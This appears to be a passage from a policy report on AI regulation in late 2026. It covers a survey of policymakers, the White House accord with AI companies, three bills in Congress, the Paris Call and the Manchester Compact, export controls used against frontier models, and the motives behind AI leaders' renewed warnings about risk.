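The survey cannot show what American policymakers in general believe, because the institute chose whom to approach and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the project. At the launch, the report's lead author overstated the results, describing respondents as "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years, though only a third expected it.

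Still, the respondents handle other grave threats for a living, and many did not share the White House's public confidence. Of the 42 who answered questions on cybersecurity, 93% wanted mandatory rules to reduce the risks from AI. The institute notes that this anonymous support has not led to broad public calls for such rules.

### Promises and laws

Trump dismissed the September calls for limits as a "conspiracy", and Republican congressional leaders did little, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). But Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, so the division was not purely partisan.

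On 29 September Trump hosted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they signed a one-page accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and that Trump considered it "morally binding". The accord has no legal force. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

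Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

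Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and could pass a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. That is 290 votes in a full House, so even after their large win, Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans, as well as Republican senators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published by the conservative magazine National Review, says Amodei's ideas have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

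International efforts also consist of promises. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier.

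Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, based on the principle that humans must always control AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents the compact as a goal for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The EU stayed focused on investment. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen described plans for seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion at a leaders' meeting on 13 November.

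| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary promise |
| Three proposals in Congress | Not law |
| Paris Call | Voluntary promise |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal, not yet agreed |
| California's SB 53 | Law |
| EU strict product liability rules | Law, applies from 9 December |
| US export controls | Law, already used against AI models |

The last row may be the most surprising, because an administration that rejected calls for a slowdown had already used trade law to hold up frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials judged its abilities similar. As in 2025, officials were more willing to restrict AI when they could treat it as a security problem.

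### Why the warnings returned

New capabilities and incidents best explain the timing. Pachocki and Amodei described recent developments, and the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Public hostility explains it less well, because most of the rise in concern came in 2023, before elites turned to optimism. But AI became a more important issue to voters in autumn 2026, and Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have wanted to avoid a crackdown whose terms they did not choose.

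Sacks had written that if the companies didn't slow down voluntarily, their warnings were a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". The companies repeated the warnings four weeks after the election, which counts against the psyop charge, though by then they also had a new Congress to influence. The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. Anthropic delayed a model at some disadvantage to itself, but the wait it adopted was less than a quarter of the minimum it wants the law to impose.

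In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. That motive explains less about Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind.

Sincere fear is the hardest cause to measure. Altman asked for regulation in 2023, opposed government approval in 2025 and asked for limits in 2026. A wish to please the White House cannot explain both changes, because the first suited the new administration and the second went against it. The staff's fears are also hard to dismiss as marketing, since reporting that a company's best models are unsafe to release doesn't help sell them.

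### Warnings and investment together

AI leaders have added warnings about risk to their promises of abundance. Amodei opened both essays with cures for disease. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few company filings mention such a danger. Altman delayed OpenAI's stock market listing, saying the company needed to "make confident safety decisions", while it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

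The warnings have not kept investors away. Anthropic went public in November in a record share sale. Its shares briefly fell below the $83 offer price but traded at about $99 on the morning Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's price is not enough to judge what investors think of a slowdown. They may have welcomed it or thought it too small to matter.
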